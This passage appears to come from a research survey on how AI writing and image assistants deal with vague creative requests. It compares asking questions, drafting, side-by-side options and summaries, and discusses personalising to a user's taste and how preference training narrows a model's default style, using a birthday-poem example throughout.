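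The researchers tested the assistants on a simulated user with a particular image in mind, and allowed 15 questions. On 30 artistic scenes, they scored how well the final picture matched a full description of the target, from 0 to 1. Drawing straight from the short prompt scored 0.35 on average, and the first assistant scored 0.69. The best assistant scored 0.96 without using the graph to choose its questions. Its language model was given only the conversation and some principles for good questions, such as not repeating anything and being easy to answer. The remaining assistant gave its language model the graph as well and scored 0.86. It relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes wrong.

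People were less impressed than the automatic scores suggest. Raters ranked four pictures for each target, three of them drawn by the assistants. One of those three came first more than 80% of the time on average, compared with the 75% expected by chance. On one set of everyday and cartoon images, the picture drawn without any questions had the most accurate content 21.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. The models date from 2024, and current ones would surely ask and draw better.

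### Training an assistant to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask useful questions by rewarding it for recovering details they had removed from descriptions of photographs. They removed between 1 and 15 details per description, choosing important ones more often. One request described a yellow caution sign on a pole but left out the black horse and buggy painted on it. The assistant, a small open model named Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each missing detail before writing its description for the image generator.

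During training, the assistant had 32 conversations about the same request, and the researchers compared each one with the average:

$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} r_k$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for conversation $j$. If conversations recovered four of eight hidden details on average and one recovered six, that one would get $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$, and training would make the assistant more likely to write what it wrote there. If the assistant could guess a detail without asking, that detail would tend to appear in most of the 32 descriptions and raise the average too, so guessing it would add little to this difference.

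Training made a large difference in simulation:

| Hidden details recovered | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The second row shows that almost all of the improvement came from asking, not from better guessing. When trained assistants were left to decide when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did slightly worse than the ordinary version, even with impatient users (65.9% against 69.1%).

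Next, 76 people tried to recreate photographs over 456 rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The image generator then produced one picture.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
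| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions and finished sooner, although questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17. The final pictures were also slightly closer to the photographs. The researchers measured closeness with cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that a model computes for two images and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Among rounds with the same photograph and the same number of answers, similarity was 0.014 higher with the trained assistant. Without that adjustment, the question-and-answer stage raised similarity by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, so neither set of questions changed the pictures much. One likely reason is that people had already written a median of 74 words before the first question, which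 left far less to find out than a nine-word request would.

The trained assistant also asked broader questions. It favoured questions such as what specific details the buildings should have, while the untrained one asked things like "What color are the lanterns?" An audit of the simulated conversations found the same pattern. About 81% of the details in the user's answers came from questions that named a topic but not the property, and 31% of the answers contained at least two hidden details.

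That is an efficient way to question someone looking at a photograph, because they can describe what they see. The daughter has nothing to look at, so if the assistant asks what details her poem should include, she has to invent them, which is much of the work she wanted help with.

### Making questions easier to answer

The form of a question affects how much work it takes to answer. Pranav M R and colleagues describe A-MPQC, a system for visual design that can ask for a free answer, a choice from a list, or a yes or no. It changes its approach as the person answers or rejects its questions. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes asking questions as pictures, so that people don't have to put a visual preference into words. For a poem, the equivalent would be two opening lines, which the user could compare in a few seconds.

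A question is also wasted if the answer is already in the conversation, or if the assistant would have done well enough without asking. Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve this. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions, and with a version trained to consider where a conversation was heading.

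To train it, they had a simulated user continue the conversation after each possible reply. The reply's reward was the average score of those continuations, and each continuation's score had three parts:

$$R = S - \min(\lambda L,\, 1) + J$$

$S$ is how well the finished work matches a reference, $L$ is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $J$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. $\lambda$ controls how heavily length counts. Under this scheme, a question about tone can score higher than a draft, even though it contains no poem, if the conversations that follow it end sooner or with a better poem.

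In the simulated writing task, the user wanted a document like an existing Medium article. BLEU scored each result by counting the short runs of words it shared with that article. The ordinary model scored 32.2, the one instructed to ask scored 35.0, and two trained versions scored 36.8 and 38.5. These gains are modest, and BLEU only measures similarity to a single article, though the same brief could have produced many good ones.

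The researchers then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. About 57% of those who used the trained assistant rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. People with the trained assistant also spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those whose assistant had instructions to ask. This implies that the instructions alone made the work about 6% slower. One participant complained that the assistant with instructions "asked me the same questions over and over", and another said the trained assistant had asked them to repeat information.

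Everyone in that study had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so even a perfect first draft couldn't have made the conversation shorter than that. The result is more relevant to a personal statement, which people expect to work on for a while, than to a birthday poem. The trained assistant also tended to ask too much in a separate test of factual questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the ordinary model.

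### Making an attempt

If the daughter likes the first poem, the work can be finished after she has spent half a minute reading. If she doesn't, the poem still works as a question, because she can say what she would change even if she couldn't have described what she wanted. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude also favours making an attempt before asking in some creative work.

Users can tire of attempts that keep missing what they want. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators by Hahn and colleagues, 83% said that having to revise their prompts repeatedly frustrated them at least occasionally, and 60% said the same about wrong assumptions. Some of that frustration depends on how much work an attempt involves. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) describes a system that turns a request into an editable design by writing code. It first makes a picture of what the finished piece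 could look like, because that is when the user can change direction most easily. A novelist's assistant could similarly write one page before it writes the chapter. A birthday poem is so short that the assistant might as well write all of it.

A more serious worry is that the daughter may fixate on the first poem and keep polishing it when she would have preferred one on another subject. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, argue that chatbots encourage such fixation by producing a finished picture straight away.

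The image tool HAICo shows ideas before it makes a full picture. Someone who wants a poster about spending less time on phones gets a grid of cards, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. The ideas come from distant subjects such as mythology and internet jokes, and one card's idea was to use the "interrupting cow" joke to break a phone habit. The user picks an idea, edits it or adds one of their own, and the tool then makes the full picture. When the user asks for a change, HAICo offers several ways to interpret the request.

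In the experiment, 24 people made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT. They explored an average of 2.88 distinct ideas with HAICo, compared with 2.04 with ChatGPT, and made 1.56 requests for changes per idea, compared with 2.94. Raters scored the HAICo posters as more novel (3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.41) but not significantly more useful. Four of the five raters had taken part in the study, although they didn't know which system had produced each poster.

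This supports Wen and colleagues' view that people explore more when they see ideas before a finished picture. But HAICo also supplied unusual ideas and had a better system for revisions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing ideas first. The experiment also didn't test side-by-side drafts, because the researchers prevented both tools from making several images at once. Five participants said ChatGPT was still useful when they already knew what they wanted. Two felt that HAICo had reduced them to guiding and selecting its ideas.

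### Two drafts side by side

Suppose the assistant writes two poems for the mother's birthday and shows the daughter both at once. The first is tender, rhymes, and calls the mother patient and generous. The second is comic, doesn't rhyme, and describes her telling off the tomato plants. The daughter laughs at the second and chooses it.

She has rejected the funeral tone without having to describe it, and before becoming attached to either poem. But the assistant can't tell from her choice whether she preferred the humour, the tomatoes or the lack of rhyme. If the drafts had differed only in tone, her choice would have been easier to interpret, but she would have seen less of what was possible. The assistant could start with two very different poems and then vary one thing at a time. Or she could say, "The second one, but less silly," and the assistant would learn more than it would from her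 choice alone.

Some image tools rely on such choices. In APPO, described by Pranav M R and colleagues, people pick the pictures they prefer, and the program works out how to change the prompt. This spares them from rewriting the prompt themselves, but it depends on the first prompt containing the essentials. APPO's developers acknowledge that it struggles to recover something as basic as a missing main object. Similarly, if neither draft of the birthday poem mentions the father's death, the assistant can't learn from the user's choice between them that he died last spring.

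*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier system that used pairs of images in much the same way. Its tests simulated the user's choices from how closely each image resembled a hidden target. Such tests can show whether a program can find a fixed preference from choices alone, but not what happens when seeing the images changes the preference.

The person may also want to control how different the alternatives are. *IdeaBlocks* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studied seven people designing mascots with image generators and found that the participants had no reliable way to do this. Some added phrases such as "various styles" to their prompts, but the results were either random or nearly identical. In response, the researchers built a tool of the same name that lets users choose what to vary, where to start and how far to move from that starting point. For a music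 festival's mascot, someone might choose to vary the character, start from "street musician" and move a slider to its widest setting. The tool's suggestions then include a dog with a ukulele and a ticketing robot.

Twelve designers spent 20 minutes with IdeaBlocks and 20 minutes with a similar tool that took ordinary written prompts. They generated an average of 123 images with IdeaBlocks and 58 with the other tool. They also found it much easier with IdeaBlocks to express how much variation they wanted, rating it 5.8 out of 7 against 3.7 for the other tool. The two most different images in each session differed more with IdeaBlocks, but that difference tends to grow with the number of images anyway. The designers weren't significantly more satisfied with the creativity of their IdeaBlocks results, and they didn't find the exploration significantly more efficient.

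That seems reasonable, because more options take longer to choose from. A designer can dismiss a picture in a second or two, but the daughter would need about three-quarters of an hour to read 123 poems of ninety words each.

### Showing what the assistant has understood

The fourth option is to show the user an interpretation of the request. Hegemann and colleagues built ToMigo to do this for graphic design. From a short brief and some example pictures, it produces a list of design decisions about purpose, concept, content and style, with reasons connecting them. For a book of magic tricks, one item might specify a cartoon style, and another a bright blue background because the colour suits that style. The user can edit or delete an item, or lock it so that ToMigo doesn't change it.

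In ToMigo's first study, participants described designs they wanted. Across 280 design ideas, they rated the list as a very good match for what they had in mind, averaging 4.22 out of 5. But the pictures ToMigo made from the list averaged 3.98, statistically equivalent to the 4.02 for pictures made without it. So an accurate interpretation didn't lead to a better picture. However, participants couldn't correct the list in this study, and the main reason to show users the list is to let them correct it.

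The study also shows how much a brief leaves out. After writing the brief and collecting pictures, but before seeing any design, participants listed the features they wanted. About half of these were in the brief and another 35% followed from it. The remaining 16% had little connection to it or contradicted it. Hegemann and colleagues take this as a sign that people's intentions were developing, but participants may have had some of those features in mind all along. Either way, no assistant could have worked them out from the brief, but a person who saw the assistant's plan might have noticed that they were missing.

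In a second study, 31 people spent up to 15 minutes on a design of their own, using either ToMigo or an ordinary chat. ToMigo users agreed more that the system had helped them work out how to produce the best possible design (3.88 against 3.07). The two groups didn't differ significantly on the rest of the questionnaire, which covered things such as giving instructions and forming an intention. One participant used the list "like a sticky note" to check that the AI had understood each part. Another told the AI that the blue "doesn't fit the vibe" and let it find a different colour.

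A summary works best for decisions that people can judge from a description. The daughter would immediately object to "includes a joke about growing old together". But she might approve "a tender, rhyming poem in three stanzas" and then find that the poem sounded like the readings at her father's funeral, which she couldn't have known from the summary.

### Where each response wins

None of these studies compares all four responses on the same task, but a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the right poem is worth 100 points to the daughter. She loses 10 points each time she answers a question or explains a correction, 5 for each poem she reads and 2 for each one-line summary. Assume she eventually gets the right poem whatever the assistant does first, so the responses differ only in how many points she loses along the way.

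If she is equally likely to want a comic or a tender poem, a single attempt has the right tone half the time and leaves her with 95 points. When the tone is wrong, she has to explain the problem and read a second poem, which leaves her with 80, so the average is 87.5. Two drafts, one in each tone, always leave her with 90. The same method gives the other figures, but in the row for a long story, reading a draft takes away 20 points instead of 5.

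| Situation | Ask | Attempt | Two drafts | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short poem, either tone equally likely | 85 | 87.5 | 90 | 88 |
| Short poem, tender 90% likely | 85 | 93.5 | 90 | 92 |
| Long story, either tone equally likely | 70 | 65 | 60 | 73 |
| Short poem, depends on a fact only she knows | 85 | 80 | 75 | 83 |
| Short poem, she can't tell until she reads one | 77.5 | 87.5 | 90 | 85.5 |

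The point values are invented, but the reasons the order changes are realistic. An attempt is best when the assistant can probably guess what she wants. Two drafts are best when the work is short and there are two likely directions. A summary is best when a draft would take a long time to read, because she has to reply only if the summary is wrong. A question is best when the assistant has almost no chance of guessing the answer, as with her father's death, provided the assistant asks about the right thing.

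Most of the experiments on asking leave out the case in the last row, where the daughter doesn't know which tone she wants. Her answer to "comic or tender?" is then no better than a coin toss, and asking ranks last. The simulated users in Hahn and colleagues' study and the participants in Pranav M R and colleagues' study were all trying to reproduce an existing picture, so they always had an answer available. Copying a picture is a good test of whether an assistant can collect information, but someone who hasn't decided what they want needs something to react to, and may be happy with a result that no earlier answer would have predicted.

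An assistant can also combine these responses. For the birthday poem, it could write a comic draft and a tender one, then ask underneath, "Is there anything the poem shouldn't mention?" The daughter can ignore the question if nothing comes to mind. If she answers, the assistant learns what to leave out, which it couldn't have learned from the drafts.

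## Whether a person's taste and style can be learned

An assistant that already knew the daughter's taste wouldn't need to ask about tone or write a second draft. Personalisation means fitting outputs to one person's taste or style, using their past choices, samples of their work or stated preferences. It can save the daughter effort only if her taste differs from other people's, stays roughly the same from week to week, and shows in what she has already chosen or written.

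### How much of taste is personal

Psychologists have a method for separating the taste people share from the taste that is private to each of them. As Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, explain, Hönekopp introduced it in 2006 in a study of facial attractiveness. Everyone rates the same faces twice. Faces that nearly everyone rates highly, or nearly everyone rates poorly, add to the shared part. If one person likes a face more than others do, and does so on both occasions, that adds to the private part. Changes between the two occasions mostly count as noise. The private share of taste is then

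$$\text{private share} = \frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}}$$

where each $V$ is a variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread for that reason. For faces, Hönekopp found that private and shared taste mattered about equally.

Leder and colleagues applied the method to art by having 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Half the women followed their own taste, and the rest guessed what people in general would like. Among those following their own taste, the private variance for paintings was 1.34 and the shared variance 0.46, so the private share was 74%. For faces it was 36%. If differences in how generously people rate also count as taste, the private shares rise to 79% and 44%.

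Other studies have measured how much people's tastes agree. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) reports that Vessel and colleagues found 66% agreement for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. In *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), Vessel suggests that people could come to value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of these matter more for everyday decisions. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* concludes that taste in voices, like taste in art, varies widely from person to person.

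The private part of taste may have a simple structure. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, found that people differ mainly in how close their taste is to the average, and that people with unusual taste in images tend to have unusual taste in sounds too. If that holds for poems, a model trained on average taste would already suit people whose taste is close to average, and an assistant could learn something useful about the daughter just by finding out whether hers is.

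### Whether people agree with themselves

People's own ratings are only fairly consistent over time. In Leder and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a woman's ratings in the two weeks averaged 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for paintings, where 1 is perfect consistency. In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017), 76 people aged 3 to 99 ranked sets of eight pictures by preference twice, two weeks apart. Undergraduates were the most consistent group, but even they moved each picture by about one place on average. Children aged 3 to 6 moved each picture by about two places, close to the 2.6 expected from random ordering.

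This inconsistency limits what any model of taste can achieve. Suppose a model predicts which of two pictures someone will rate higher. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that it picks the right one is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the person's ratings. Leder and colleagues' variances give $\rho$ for two imaginary models, one that knows the average taste perfectly and one that also knows the individual's private taste perfectly:

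| Best possible accuracy on pairs | Average taste only | Individual taste |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings | 64% | 83% |
| Faces | 75% | 85% |

So personalisation could add at most 19 percentage points for abstract paintings, and only about 10 for faces. Even with perfect knowledge of someone's taste, an assistant would wrongly predict their preference in about one pair in six, because people's ratings vary from one occasion to another. The calculation gives a sense of scale for the results that follow, but it depends on one sample of young women, and nobody has published the equivalent variances for birthday poems.

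### Making a reward model personal

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, whoever asked for it. The simplest way to make the score personal is to give each person their own weights on a shared set of qualities. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, did this for images. They had a model label 50,000 pictures for about 500 visual attributes, such as mood and colour palette, and compressed the attributes into 50 dimensions. The score of picture $y$ for user $u$ is then

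$$r_u(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{50} (G_k + b_{u,k})\, s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k(y)$ is the picture's score on dimension $k$, $G_k$ is the weight that people in general give that dimension, and $b_{u,k}$ is the difference between this user's weight and the general one. The researchers chose the weights that best explained each person's past choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty for large differences. Someone with few recorded choices therefore gets nearly average weights.

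Suppose the model scored poems on just two qualities, humour and rhyme, with average weights of 0.5 and 0.8. A comic poem that rhymes scores 1.3, and an equally comic one that doesn't rhyme scores 0.5, so the model predicts that 69% of people would choose the rhyming one. If the daughter's past choices lower her weight on rhyme by 1.2, the rhyming poem's score drops to 0.1, and her chance of choosing it falls to 40%.

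A reward model can also represent a person as a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learns along with its other parameters. This is hard for a new user. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) have a new user rate 15 pictures, find the five known users with the most similar taste, and blend their embeddings. *Premier* (2026) also represents a new user as a mixture of known ones, based on eight choices. It found that this worked better than learning an embedding from scratch when the user's history was short.

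*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PAL that treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users. Fiction readers do seem to fall into groups. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), literary critics mostly fell into one cluster and lay readers into another, while writing students were split between the two.

Other methods describe a person in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a system that writes a short profile of someone from their past choices, then gives the scoring model that profile and the most informative of those choices. The image model in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers which criteria the person seems to use and scores each picture on them. The daughter could read and correct a written profile, whereas a list of 50 weights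 would mean nothing to her.

### How much a personal model gains

Cai and colleagues compared several of these methods on two text datasets. PRISM contains conversations with chatbots in which 1,287 people picked the replies they preferred, and the other dataset contains 40 people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Most personalized methods barely improved on a single model for everyone. Their own method, which learns starting weights that need only a small adjustment to fit a new person, did best.

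| Accuracy on pairs | Data per person | Impersonal | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (Cai and colleagues) | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Summaries (Cai and colleagues) | 50 choices | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Images (Maerten and colleagues) | 15 ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Images (Bai and colleagues) | 31 to 60 choices | 69.3% | 77.1% |

Studies of text have found small gains, but on material that isn't creative. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used questions about arts and entertainment, which are closer to creative work, and found almost no gain. The best of the four personal models they trained scored 60.0%, against 59.3% for an impersonal model of the same size. But their data had only one question per user, so the personal models had very little to learn from.

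Averages also hide users whom a model serves badly. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, one version of Cai and colleagues' method picked the preferred reply only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Some of these low scores may be due to bad luck, since each user had only a few conversations in the test. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization (2025)* likewise acknowledges that for some users, no adjustment may beat the ordinary response.

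Bai and colleagues' result for images is much better. For 631 people who had chosen between pictures on a public website, personal weights raised accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how many choices each person had made. Some of those choices may reflect which picture matched the prompt better, rather than taste. The researchers then used the scores to steer an image generator, adjusting the random noise each picture starts from until the picture scored higher. GPT-5.5, using a profile of each person's past choices, picked the steered picture over an ordinary one in 63% of comparisons. This doesn't show that the people themselves would have preferred the steered pictures.

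Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, trained a model on them, and used it to rewrite image prompts for six of the raters. In blind comparisons, pictures tailored to the person judging them scored 1,065 on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Pictures tailored to another participant scored 1,038 and the originals scored 1,016, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on matching the judge's own taste. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer a picture tailored to them over the original about 57% of the time, and over one tailored to someone else about 54% of the time.

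The hardest test is on pairs where people disagree, because a model of average taste can do no better than chance. Maerten and colleagues' model was right on 61.4% of those pairs for people in its training data, who had given about 320 ratings each on average, and on 55.2% for newcomers with 15 ratings. A handful of ratings therefore captures a little of a person's individual taste, and hundreds capture more, though still far from all of it. The model does better when preferences are strong, reaching nearly 80% when the researchers left out pairs that a person had rated almost equally.

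A model that can estimate its uncertainty about a person's taste could ask for more choices when that uncertainty is high. *The Missing Coefficients (2026)* describes a method that blends several models, each specialised in a different quality, using weights learned from a person's choices. The method also estimates how uncertain those weights are. In simulations, ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so about 89% of the time after only 10 or 25 choices. An assistant with these estimates could follow the daughter's past choices on rhyme, where it has plenty of evidence, and still ask her about tone.

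### Midjourney's profiles

The image generator Midjourney has offered personalisation since June 2024. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, the company explained that prompts leave many details undefined, and that its algorithms had been filling them in with the combined preferences of the Midjourney community. With personalisation, users pick the picture they prefer from each pair they are shown. At first, they needed 200 rankings or likes before they could apply their taste by adding a short code to a prompt (Dataconomy, 2024).

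Midjourney later reduced the minimum to 40 ratings, according to its announcement *Profiles and Moodboards*. The company expects a profile to be "fairly stable" by 200 and to keep improving up to 2,000. Users can keep several profiles for different projects, or skip the ratings and upload a "moodboard" of images for the model to draw on. For version 7, users had to set up a profile before generating anything, according to *How do I enable Personalization?*, a help page for niji・journey, Midjourney's anime-style sister product.

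Midjourney's figures fit the research fairly well, since both suggest that a few dozen choices help and hundreds help more. But the company hasn't published how often a stable profile predicts what someone will like, so it isn't clear how accurate a profile is after 200 ratings.

The method also suits pictures much better than poems. Ranking 200 pairs of pictures takes about 17 minutes at five seconds a pair. Reading 200 pairs of ninety-word poems would take nearly three hours, which is too long to spend on a birthday card. A writing assistant would have to learn from what the daughter already does, such as which drafts she keeps and what she changes in them.

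### Writing in a person's own style

Taste is what someone likes, and style is how they write. A woman might love spare, unrhymed poetry and still write to her mother in long, chatty sentences full of exclamation marks. An assistant can learn her taste from which poems she prefers over others, but it needs samples of her own writing to sound like her.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested whether five samples are enough. They used news articles, work emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 ordinary writers. For each test, a model received five pieces by one person and a summary of a sixth, and wrote its own version of the sixth. A separate program, trained to tell whether two texts have the same author, then compared that version with the original. On pairs of human texts, such programs were right about 90% of the time. The table shows how often they accepted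 the AI version as the same person's work, across the models tested:

| Kind of writing | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high figures for news are weak evidence that the models can imitate a writer, because the programs accepted nearly as many articles from models that had never seen the writer's work. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the programs may have identified them from the content alone. The programs rejected about four in five imitations of blogs, which are the most personal of the four kinds of writing and probably the closest to a daughter's birthday message.

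Giving the models up to ten samples made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new piece made the results worse, possibly because a narrower selection showed less of the writer's range. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably do better. Wang and colleagues used no human judges, so the experiment can't show whether the writers' friends would have noticed the difference.

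Training a model on a writer's work brings it much closer to the writer's style than showing it a few samples. Chakrabarty (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had expert writers and AI models produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Some models were only prompted with instructions and examples, while others were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the author's books. Twenty-eight readers with graduate training in creative writing and a group of college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the expert writers'. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

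*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert readers strongly preferred human writing to imitations by prompted models, but preferred the imitations when the models were fine-tuned. Lay readers preferred the AI writing.

Machines can therefore learn a distinctive literary style if they have enough examples of it. But the fine-tuned models learned from authors' complete works, and most people have written nothing comparable. The daughter may have years of messages to her mother, which could be enough for some fine-tuning, but messages are a different kind of writing from poems. Wang and colleagues tested imitation only within one kind of writing, so it's unclear how well a style learned from messages would carry over to verse. Even a poem that closely matches her style may not feel like her own work, as with the fine-tuned postcards in Draxler and colleagues' experiment.

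### Taste that changes with the occasion

Inferring a person's taste from a record of past choices assumes that all of them reflect one taste, but what people like depends partly on what they have just seen. Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring (2014), in *Beauty in abstract paintings*, found that people judged paintings more beautiful after seeing less beautiful ones, and less beautiful after seeing more beautiful ones. In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, people's average liking for a set of paintings rose after they had seen them repeatedly. So if the daughter picks a tender poem straight after two bad comic ones, her choice may be due more to the quality of the comic poems than to her own taste.

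What someone wants also depends on what the work is for. Midjourney's separate profiles handle this well when people know in advance that they want one look for a children's book and another for a band's posters, but they don't help when circumstances change. The daughter may have chosen sentimental verse for every birthday until last year. An assistant that had learned this would confidently write another tender poem, which would now sound to her like the readings at her father's funeral.

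### Being held to past choices

A profile can also narrow what a person gets to see. The makers of niji・journey warn users that if they rate only pictures of women, their personal style "will lack the ability to draw a good man". Such a user may have nothing against pictures of men, but the system can't distinguish a dislike from missing ratings.

The gap can then maintain itself. If the assistant shows the daughter only tender poems because she chose tender ones before, she can only choose more tender poems, and her record will make that preference look more and more certain. The same problem occurs in Chan and colleagues' slot-machine model.

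Optimising a prompt for someone's taste can change the picture's whole setting. To check their model, Maerten and colleagues optimised the same prompt twice for one person, starting from a picture of plants against raw concrete walls. Both times the rewritten prompt moved the scene to a "mystical forest". The researchers take this as evidence that the model had found a stable preference, and it may have. But the person's prompt hadn't mentioned a forest, and someone who likes misty forests doesn't necessarily want one in every picture.

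When a system has little information about someone, it may also limit them to what similar people choose. Maerten and colleagues' model uses age, gender and nationality, and it made pictures aimed at younger users more saturated. Those colours may suit younger users on average but still annoy a twenty-year-old who prefers grey.

An assistant can avoid most of this by occasionally offering something outside the profile. For a short poem, that could be a second draft in a different tone. If the daughter chooses it, the assistant learns something it could not have learned from her old choices. She should also be able to see her profile, switch it off for one request and delete parts of it, since she may know that her taste has changed long before her choices show it.

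### Habits a person would rather lose

Another difficulty with imitating someone's style is that people don't like everything about how they write. The daughter's messages might be full of apologies or nervous jokes. An imitation that included them would be accurate, and a program like the ones Wang and colleagues used would score it higher for that, but she might be embarrassed to read it.

If an assistant learned a second-language writer's style from old emails, it might reproduce mistakes the writer has spent years trying to get rid of. Similarly, an assistant that learned from a novelist's earlier books, which all open with the weather, would keep opening chapters that way even after the novelist had decided to stop.

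Letting people choose the samples would help, since the daughter could pick the toast she was proud of and leave out her work emails. A short written description of her style that she could edit would also help. She might keep "long sentences, family nicknames, very direct" and cross out "apologises a lot". In a minute of editing, she could show the assistant which habits she wanted to keep, which it could not learn from any number of old messages.

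## Where default style comes from and whether it makes work more alike

When the daughter says nothing about style and the assistant has no record of her taste, it writes in its default style. She may be happy with that. But many other people ask for birthday poems in just as few words, and if the assistant answers them all in that style, guests at different parties will hear much the same poem.

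A language model learns from all kinds of text, so it could in principle write the poem in thousands of ways. It settles on one in large part because of what developers do to the model after this initial training.

### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the poems

In the earlier example of rhyming poems, preference training turned a 60% majority among raters into 98% of the poems. Working with odds shows why. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a spare poem and 40% prefer an ornate one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater picks the spare poem are $e^d$, where $d$ is its lead in score. The scores that best fit the raters' choices therefore satisfy

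$$e^d = \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5, \quad\text{so}\quad d = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

If the penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour has weight $\tau$, ideal training multiplies the starting odds by $e^{d/\tau}$, which here equals $1.5^{1/\tau}$:

$$\frac{P(\text{spare})}{P(\text{ornate})} = \frac{P_0(\text{spare})}{P_0(\text{ornate})} \times 1.5^{1/\tau}$$

$P_0$ is the probability before preference training and $P$ is the probability after it. If the model began at even odds and $\tau$ is 0.1, the odds of a spare poem become $1.5^{10}$, or about 57.7 to 1, so the model writes one about 98% of the time. Someone who wanted an ornate poem would need nearly 60 attempts on average.

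Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and report that developers typically choose weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a model that began at even odds would write the spare poem:

| Raters who prefer the spare poem | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
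| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

With a weight of 1, the model would write each kind of poem as often as people prefer it, but with a weight of 0.01, a 51 to 49 preference for one kind would be enough to make the other rare.

A poem also involves many other choices. If raters split 60–40 on five independent choices and the weight is 0.1, the trained model takes the majority's side on all five in about 92% of its poems, even though only about 8% of people would want that, as calculated earlier.

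This sharpening is useful for questions with a right answer. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and 40% make a mistake, the model should give the correct answer every time, not repeat the mistake 40% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the data they used, and that much of this disagreement was probably random error. But the formula treats a rater's careless mistake the same way as a real preference for ornate poems.

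The 98% describes ideal training with a perfect reward model, which no developer has. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of hundreds of answers to open-ended requests. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when the raters disagreed about an answer. So the default style may not even be the one most people prefer.

The trained model's style also depends on how often the original model wrote in each style. Suppose the original model wrote spare poems 99% of the time, while 60% of raters preferred ornate ones. Even with a weight of 1, the trained model would still write spare poems 98.5% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and reports that it occurred in experiments with two small models. A reward model fitted to the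 daughter alone would avoid pooling her taste with other people's, but it wouldn't remove the original model's habits.

### Raters who prefer what is familiar

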